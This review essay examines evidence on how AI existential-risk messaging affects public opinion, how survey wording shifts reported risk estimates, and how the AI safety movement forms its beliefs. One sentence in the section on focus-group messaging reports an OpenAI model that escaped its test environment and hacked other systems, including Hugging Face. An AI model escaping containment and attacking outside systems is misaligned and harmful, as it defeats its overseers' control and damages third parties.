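AI ethics critics worry less about paralysis than about distraction. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how societies assess risk, quotes the editorial and disputes it. One version of the distraction hypothesis predicts that individuals who read about extinction will afterwards care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

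Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about its present harms, and another read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

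Participants then rated possible outcomes in up to three ways: whether AI would or could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The extinction headlines raised the first of these ratings for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. Its last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of tests.

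| Study | Rating of present harms | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

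Six of the seven estimates are positive, so people who read about extinction tended, if anything, to rate present harms slightly higher. The exception, from the second study, fits poorly with the paper's title. In that study, the headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by almost half a point, an effect that just missed the usual threshold for significance. The third study was larger and did not reproduce the effect, so it may well have been chance, but Hoes and Gilardi are right to call the results mixed.

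Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had believed the distraction argument, praised the paper and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it came out. The paper doesn't fully rule out the argument, because a rating scale lets people give high marks to everything. Somebody could rate biased software a nine both before and after reading about extinction, and still write her one letter to a politician about extinction. The published test doesn't force that choice, and it doesn't measure how editors, funders or ministries divide their limited time and money.

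Another finding has circulated in a stronger form than the data support. The University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people worry much more about present risks. Participants rated present harms as more likely within ten years, and AI as more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, and a person can sensibly worry about an unlikely disaster. Many people who warn about extinction would also rate biased software as more likely, since it already exists.

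The experiments also bear on the complaint that talk of doom exaggerates what AI can do. In the first study, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause both existential and present harms. This would fit with readers having come to think AI more powerful. But the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, which mixes up power and probability, as Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study.

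### An hour with the argument

Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, but on 11 March 2026 about 180 people at Harvard spent an hour on AI risk at an event for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

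Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked audience members before and after the event for their P(doom) if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people whose two answers they could match, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

Attendees chose between bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%. Calculated from the midpoints of these bands, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because the median could only move from one midpoint to another.

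| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of everything else about the evening, including the pressure to agree with a speaker who had just been on stage. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and even before the talk its median answer was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if people who were unimpressed were more likely to skip the second, the measured shift is too large. The speaker was also one of the paper's two authors. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most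 of these problems, including the self-selection and the social pressure.

The pattern by familiarity is more interesting than the overall shift, but it has its own weakness. Attendees rated their prior familiarity only after the event, so those whom Soares had just persuaded may have felt, looking back, that they had known very little. Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. That is a large gain for one hour on a question that divides specialists, and some of it might disappear if they heard a good critic the following week.

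Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up. With so few changes, this is better evidence that such events have little effect on experts either way than that they make experts less worried. People who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), too, AI experts' concern rose only slightly after they read short texts on AI safety, and not by enough to rule out chance.

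### Whether it matters that AI "thinks"

Some critics object to the vocabulary of AI warnings as much as to their content. They say writers who describe software as thinking, deciding or hallucinating lead the public to overrate it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans they recruited online between January and May 2026. They took neutral articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy, and edited each into two versions. For example, they wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

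Each participant answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of one version. The questions covered who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues kept 718 people in these groups after excluding those who failed a reading test. When the two technologies were pooled, the data favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. An earlier experiment, reported in a paper that Emily Bender co-wrote, also found that such language had no effect on people's trust in an AI system.

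To check that a single sitting could change anyone's mind, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risk and other severe harms. Afterwards, these readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for the whole set of answers, was about 147,000 to 1 in favour of a change in views on society and about 37 to 1 for safety testing.

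Oddly, the result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, a claim central to most warnings about catastrophe. Readers became gloomier about AI without clearly accepting that claim. But this part of the study only compares people before and after reading, and the questions about control and safety testing were different the second time, which may have affected the answers. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is the most reliable of the three.

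The Doomsday readers also described a chatbot in slightly more human terms afterwards. The ratio for this result was only 2.7 to 1, which is weak by the usual standards, although the paper calls it strong. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than its use of words like "think", at least over the course of an hour.

### Which message, and from whom

Campaigners have to choose a message now, often with weaker evidence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which the think tank CFG wrote with the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State, argues that talk of extinction has won attention but not mobilised anybody. It considers the one-sentence statement of 2023 the most successful such effort, but finds little strong evidence that this or other warnings made the public more interested in regulation. CFG attributes this to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty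 in imagining exponential growth, and the lack of a connection between the story and their own lives. It recommends talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs.

This is plausible, and it fits the experiments reasonably well, since headlines can raise people's rating of a risk without leading them to act. But the lack of a visible rise in public interest is poor evidence that the warnings failed, because interest might have fallen without them.

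Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests a compromise. In July and August 2026, separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. The firm reports that one story worked with all four groups. It starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then turns to the case of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophe. The order makes sense because each step makes the next easier to believe. Still, these were focus groups run by a commercial firm, with no random assignment, and the first sessions took place within weeks of the attack, when the news was fresh.

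Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot with 100 participants in which short explainers raised concern about AI and support for regulating it. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, published the results himself, and they justify little more than running a larger trial.

Much less is known about how the messenger matters, though older fear-appeal studies give some idea. Tannenbaum and colleagues list several experiments that varied the source's credibility. In Fukada's 1975 experiment, a frightening message without reassurance had an effect of 0.58 when it came from a credible source and −0.19 when it came from a less credible one. With reassurance, the effects were 0.89 and 0.31. A 2012 experiment also found a larger effect for the credible source (0.25 against 0.06), but a small one from 2008 found the opposite. If warnings about AI are like these cases, the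 same sentence about extinction might have quite different effects coming from a retired professor and from a chief executive with a financial stake.

Some people in the movement suspect that its spokesmen, many of them white men from the technology industry, put off anyone who doesn't resemble them. Surveys give little support to this. Women have been more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support regulation and a pause. But these surveys don't measure the effect of the speaker. An experiment could do so cheaply by giving everyone the same warning from randomly assigned speakers and comparing the responses.

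Early polling, like the focus groups, found little difference between the parties. In 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told pollsters that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. But this kind of agreement can disappear once party leaders take sides. Early in the Covid pandemic, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings. By the autumn of 2020, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while support among Democrats remained higher. An experiment run before the parties have settled on their positions cannot show how voters will respond afterwards.

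### One reading and years of coverage

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinion in the same session as the message. So did most of the fear-appeal research. Of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could sort by delay, 194 came from studies that took measurements on the same day and only 27 from studies that waited more than two weeks. The effects in those 27 were no smaller, but probably hardly any of them involved messages resembling a headline about AI. Newspaper opinion pieces are a closer comparison. In 2018 Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported that such pieces still had a measurable effect on readers' views a month later, and that Democrats and Republicans had moved by similar amounts.

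The effect of repeated coverage depends heavily on how fast each shift in opinion fades. Suppose that reading a set of headlines moves someone by 0.25 points, roughly as in Hoes and Gilardi's studies, and that she reads such a set every week. If a fifth of the accumulated shift fades each week, it levels off at 0.25 ÷ 0.2, or 1.25 points, which is a large change on a five-point scale. If four-fifths fades, it levels off at about 0.3 points, barely more than after the first reading. An experiment that measures opinion only on the day of reading captures the initial shift but not how fast it fades. The calculation assumes that the fiftieth set of headlines has as much effect as the first, which is unlikely.

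Another difficulty is that people in the control groups, who read no headlines during an experiment in 2024 or 2026, had already lived through a year or more of coverage. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more article on people who have seen many. A small result could mean that such articles never have much effect, or that earlier ones had already changed most readers' views almost as much as they could. Kestin and Soares found the largest shifts among people who had heard the least, which fits the second explanation, though their design can't establish it.

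Outside the laboratory, people also choose what to read. Someone who finds the subject unbearable can skip the article, whereas Hou and colleagues gave their participants a comprehension test. The theory of fear appeals predicts that frightened people who see no remedy will avoid the subject, and an experiment that requires everyone to read to the end will mostly miss that avoidance. Real readers also see replies. They may read an extinction warning one day and a column calling it a sales pitch the next, and the two together could leave their opinions unchanged or make them contemptuous of both writers.

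Researchers can randomise real news coverage. In a study published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects in weeks that the researchers picked at random. Public discussion of those subjects on Twitter rose substantially. A similar trial on AI could follow people for months and compare weeks of alarming coverage with ordinary weeks. It would still cover far less time than the period since 2023, for which the main evidence is opinion polls. Those polls can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the AI systems themselves, which improved a great deal over the same period.

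## How the wording of a question changes the risk people report

A poll's results depend on how the pollster words the question and how an editor adds up the answers. In mid-September 2026, while Jacob Coxon's resignation was still in the news, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico about the danger AI poses to humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The sum is correct, but the largest of these three groups chose "moderate", which has no number attached, so someone who puts the chance at 2% could honestly choose it. A headline saying that five in six Americans don't think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity would have been just as accurate.

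News reports leave out even more detail when they cover surveys of researchers. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has questioned authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. In its 2023 survey, the median answer to the main question about extinction, meaning the guess of the respondent in the middle, was 5%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported this as a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". But the question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which everybody might survive, and the version that mentioned losing control, as Gizmodo did, had a median of 10%. TIME described the result better, writing that a majority thought there was at least a 5% chance of extinction "or similarly severe outcomes".

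### Asking researchers for a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2023 survey, reports answers from 2,778 researchers. Randomly chosen groups answered different versions of the same question, so any large difference between groups should come from the wording.

In one question, AI Impacts asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the probability by fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. One guess is that people who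 see "40 years" on the form take it as a hint that 40 years is a reasonable time to wait.

The date that newspapers quoted, 2047, is an average of the two groups' quite different answers. To get it, analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

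Another change of wording had a much larger effect. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. This is odd, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asked whether the respondents really expected the world to have AI that does everything better than people and then largely leave it unused for several generations. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions told people to consider only what would be feasible.

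Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. They note that people who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the job hardest to automate may have led them to give later dates. Only people who got the task question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

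AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates had moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. A campaigner who wants a law this year can quote the earlier date from the same survey that a lobbyist who wants to wait can cite for the later one.

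### Four versions of the extinction question

In 2023 nearly every respondent gave two estimates of the chance of something like extinction. Everyone got the question in the first row of the table, which asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then got one of the other three questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording, medians and means.

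| What the respondent estimated | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues call these answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians. But people rated the third row as more probable than the second, which cannot be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about the invasion of Poland. The 100-year limit did lower the answers, as it should.

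The first row has the lowest mean by far, although it is the only one that assumes the powerful machines will be built. Most of this is probably because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so every point they gave to catastrophe had to be taken from another outcome.

Between 2023 and 2024 the researchers' median answer to the question in the second row doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median jumped because people answer in round numbers. If hardly anyone says 7%, the median stays at 5% while fewer than half of the respondents say 10% or more, and moves to 10% once more than half do. Portfolio reports that 51% gave at least 10% in 2024, across the three extinction questions combined. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 47%, so a shift of four or five percentage points was enough to double the median.

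A median can also stay the same while the answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, the same as in the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The most extreme result of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. In a survey published in 2023, it asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. Others saw the odds of familiar events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", giving a median of 1 in 15 million.

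The second format made extinction look 750,000 times less likely, at 1 in 15 million instead of 1 in 20 (5 per cent).

One explanation is that percentages work badly for small risks. Most people answer in whole numbers, so the smallest risk they can easily express is 1%, and many may use 5% to mean "not very likely". If so, answers given as odds are closer to what people believe. One of the institute's researchers has described the result as a problem of measuring low probabilities rather than a framing effect in the usual sense.

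Another explanation is that the examples lowered people's estimates. Someone who has just read about lightning will probably choose a number typical of rare accidents, whether or not extinction is that unlikely. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, is hard to defend as a considered view. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out by 2100 from natural causes alone. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk may well be lower, but the median answer was more than a thousand times lower than that figure, and it also covered nuclear war and engineered viruses.

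Most people probably had no figure in mind until the institute asked for one. The survey can't show whether this is true because it changed the format and the examples at the same time. A better survey would have four groups, two giving percentages and two giving odds, with only one group in each pair shown examples. A fifth group could see examples of fairly common misfortunes, to test whether higher-risk examples also raise people's answers.

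AI Impacts also asks for percentages, and Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, discusses the worry that a researcher who writes 5% may really mean 0.01% or far less. That could be true of some of the 5% answers. It is much less plausible for the 26% of respondents in 2024 who gave at least 25%, because hardly anyone says "one in four" about a risk they consider negligible. Practice with small probabilities may matter too, since people with strong forecasting records gave a median of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 in a 2022 tournament.

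### When a share of votes became a probability

In November 2025 the same institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which included three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

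Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the slow scenario was rather fast and that respondents could not choose a slower one. A researcher from the institute replied that respondents had been asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered worlds with less progress. He agreed to add the words "best matching" to the report. He also said that some respondents had complained that the slow scenario had already happened.

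The second and more damaging objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back in 2030, which is not the same as the probability that the scenario happens. The institute had a good reason to ask about votes, because someone can count them in 2030 and reward accurate forecasts, whereas nobody can measure "rapid" directly.

Suppose an expert expects the panel to be unanimous, with everyone choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and nobody choosing it otherwise. If she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, her average forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is also 23%. Now suppose she expects the panel to be split, with 80% choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% choosing it even if it isn't. If *p* is her probability of rapid progress, her forecast is 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which equals 23% when *p* is only 5%. A forecast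 of 23% is compatible with either expectation about the panel, and the institute had not asked which one people held.

By early December the institute had corrected both its report and its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording is clumsier than the original but accurate. The original had already spread, and a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) that month still gave 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario.

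Even writers who know that wording affects answers sometimes shorten the question when they report a forecast. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous puzzles in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the same figure for AI "solving" one, although the review itself warns of "significant framing effects" in expert surveys.

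### Do the researcher surveys exaggerate?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints about the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

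Dietterich's second point is right about one of the four extinction questions. The other three don't assume that such machines will exist, and their means were higher. Van Erven's complaint is also fair, but the one version that gave a cause, loss of control, produced the highest figures, so more detail might have made the answers more alarming.

Both men have a stronger case about emphasis. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. In 2024 it was 83%, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, as Portfolio reports. These results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry mostly about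 deepfakes. Grace and colleagues also found in 2023 that 55% of respondents attributed the public's concerns about future risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, a figure that skeptics of AI risk could use as a headline.

Other critics asked who had answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, ignored her invitation. She noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and guessed that junior people were more likely to reply because they get less email. She was partly right, as authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part. Those who did were about as worried as everyone else, but 48% of respondents with 20 years or more in their field gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% overall.

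AI Impacts received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. Grace cites an analysis that puts the typical rate for mailing lists this large at about 10%, which is also what the 2024 survey got. Her team offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people keen to discuss extinction would be no more likely to reply. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as the whole group, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't be producing that figure.

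This doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who don't take the survey because they dislike the questions. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they could be around 10% of those who didn't reply, though she doubts it is that many. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, about 53% of the researchers would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That small majority would keep the median at 5% or higher. The median would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of all the people who didn't reply would have answered 5% or more.

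Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from backers of effective altruism. That is a claim about motive, and anyone who suspects a trick can check the questions and anonymised answers, which are public. The hardest objection is that nobody has a sound basis for such numbers, and Grace concedes much of it. She calls them rough estimates and thinks they are mainly useful for showing that it was wrong to say nobody who works in AI is worried. The answers to each of the four questions support her on that point.

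### Reading a quoted P(doom)

Three of the personal estimates in this table date from September 2026. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports them with their conditions, which more sources should do. The last row comes from a survey of leading figures in existential risk, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | On what condition |
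|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | Not stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (reportedly) | 70% | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| AI researchers, 2024 (Portfolio) | Median 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | None |
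| Existential-risk specialists, February 2026 | Median 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None |

The meaning of a risk estimate depends first on what event it refers to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. The paper defined "catastrophic" as roughly more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. NDTV gave the definition correctly, but under the headline *Will AI End Humanity?*, which is about a different event.

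The deadline matters just as much. Hubinger's 10% sounds milder than the specialists' 25%, but a 10% risk in every decade would add up to about 54% by 2100. Conditions matter too, since Williams's 70% applies only if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. For someone who thinks there is an even chance of that, this scenario adds 35 percentage points to the total risk, before counting any risk that remains if AI is regulated or slowed down.

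When reading a survey, it helps to know who was invited, how many replied, whether they answered in percentages or odds, and whether the published figure is a mean, a median or the share of answers above a threshold. Specialists who have spent their careers trying to prevent extinction can be expected to give it a higher probability than a random sample of machine-learning authors would. That may be because they know more, or because worried people choose that career.

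People who have read one estimate may repeat it as their own, so it also helps to know where a number came from. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models one of AI Impacts' questions. Their median answer was 10.0%, the same as the researchers' median in 2024, and their answers varied far less than those of human experts. According to the paper, the models are probably repeating published polls from their training data, so a chatbot's estimate of 10% is hardly independent of those polls.

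## How the AI safety movement forms and spreads its beliefs

Members of the AI safety movement largely agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. How much weight outsiders should give this agreement depends on how members reached it. People who read the same forum, went through the same fellowship and are paid by the same foundation may be repeating one another.

### From a mailing list to government

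Worry about AI risk is older than the AI safety movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would come closer to dominating people as they grew more capable.

The movement grew out of the Extropians mailing list of the 1990s, where people who hoped to live for centuries and settle space discussed the technology that might make this possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both posted on it. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the institute now called MIRI, which at first aimed to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine wouldn't be kind by default and began warning people about it instead.

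In 2003 Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose goal of making paperclips leads it to turn everything within reach into them. AI risk later gained readers through LessWrong, and donors and recruits through effective altruism. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Even so, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics regarded the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reported that the field still had no independent conference.

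The movement's ideas also helped start the companies it now warns about. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and is now one of its harshest critics, said in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had moved in the same circles before co-founding DeepMind. Torres also said that Sam Altman credits Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in building human-level AI.

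People have moved freely between companies, nonprofits and government. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He then became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Ahmed and colleagues' study

In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding effective altruist and longtermist causes, including AI safety, through the FTX Future Fund. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, wondered what this would do for a tight-knit community that already had members in influential places. She, Jaźwińska and other colleagues published their answer in *First Monday* as *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024).

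"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" calls the movement an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The paper examines four of the movement's activities: building a community through web forums and careers advice, forecasting, writing research papers, and running prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. She decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. At every stage, people from the same community pose the question, decide what counts as a good answer and provide the next opportunity.

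*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for the field. It draws on the study's warnings about the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and about the risk of a monoculture. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders could check and challenge them.

The study is fairly convincing about how beliefs spread through the movement, but it doesn't test whether those beliefs are true. It also excludes other communities by design, so readers can't tell how unusual this is. Young physicists also have clubs, textbooks, mentors and prizes, though physicists don't usually tell students that humanity's survival may depend on their choice of career, and they tend to find their mistakes sooner because they can run experiments.

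Ahmed also complains more specifically about a lack of disclosure. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used FTX money to take a term off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. She and her colleagues had also seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Researchers who take money from industry are usually expected to disclose it, and the same rule would be a very small burden on the movement.

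### How the culture acts on belief

The movement attracts people who are already inclined to accept its beliefs. *From paperclips to bombs* reports a survey of LessWrong users in which 56.5% worked in computing, 67.1% were atheists and 63.9% were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. It helps that so many of them know about computers, but selection can also produce agreement. If 1,000 students read *Superintelligence* and only the 50 who find it convincing join the movement, a poll of those 50 will show near-unanimity whether the book is right or wrong.

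Employers can filter further for people who are worried about AI. After three people left a forecasting organisation to profit from the AI boom, casebash argued in *casebash's Shortform* that such groups should be more careful about whom they hire, because people less worried about AI might use what they had learned to speed it up. That fear is reasonable for a campaign group, but it is a bad basis for hiring at an organisation that publishes forecasts, because outsiders learn much less from a forecast by people hired for being worried.

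Members have also noticed problems with recruitment. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that newcomers can come away confused about the arguments and still "believing the conclusions". *Now what?* refers to the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", which holds that anyone who recruits two people like herself has multiplied her impact. The post points out that if everyone followed this argument, nobody would be left to do the work.

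People who join the AI safety movement have often read many of the same things. Many prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings on AI, or his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, influenced their decision to join the field. Shared texts and jargon let two strangers discuss a difficult problem within minutes, but they can also cut a group off from people who have worked on the same problem under another name. Researchers in natural language processing complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers, ignore mainstream venues and keep reinventing existing methods.

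The word "safety" has a special meaning in the movement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simplest definition, under which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, including work to prevent wrongful arrests. They argue that this definition conflicts with how people in the field talk, partly because researchers tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophe. The ambiguity has practical consequences. Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, note that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with existing harms.

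Members of the movement also like to attach probabilities to their beliefs, which helps when events settle the question. A common rule scores each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so someone who gave 90% to an event that never happened scores 0.81, and someone who gave 10% scores 0.01. Lower is better, and over many questions the scores show who is confidently wrong. Nobody can score a P(doom) this way, but it looks like a scorable forecast, so people give it some of the same authority. A number also spreads more easily than the reasoning behind it, and a newcomer who hears that a famous researcher says 20% will probably not settle on 1%.

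The forums give most influence to people who already have it. On LessWrong, moderators review every newcomer's first post, and votes from users with a high reputation count for more. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, people need "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. These rules keep out a lot of bad posts, but they also let people whose views were popular in the past help decide which new views others see.

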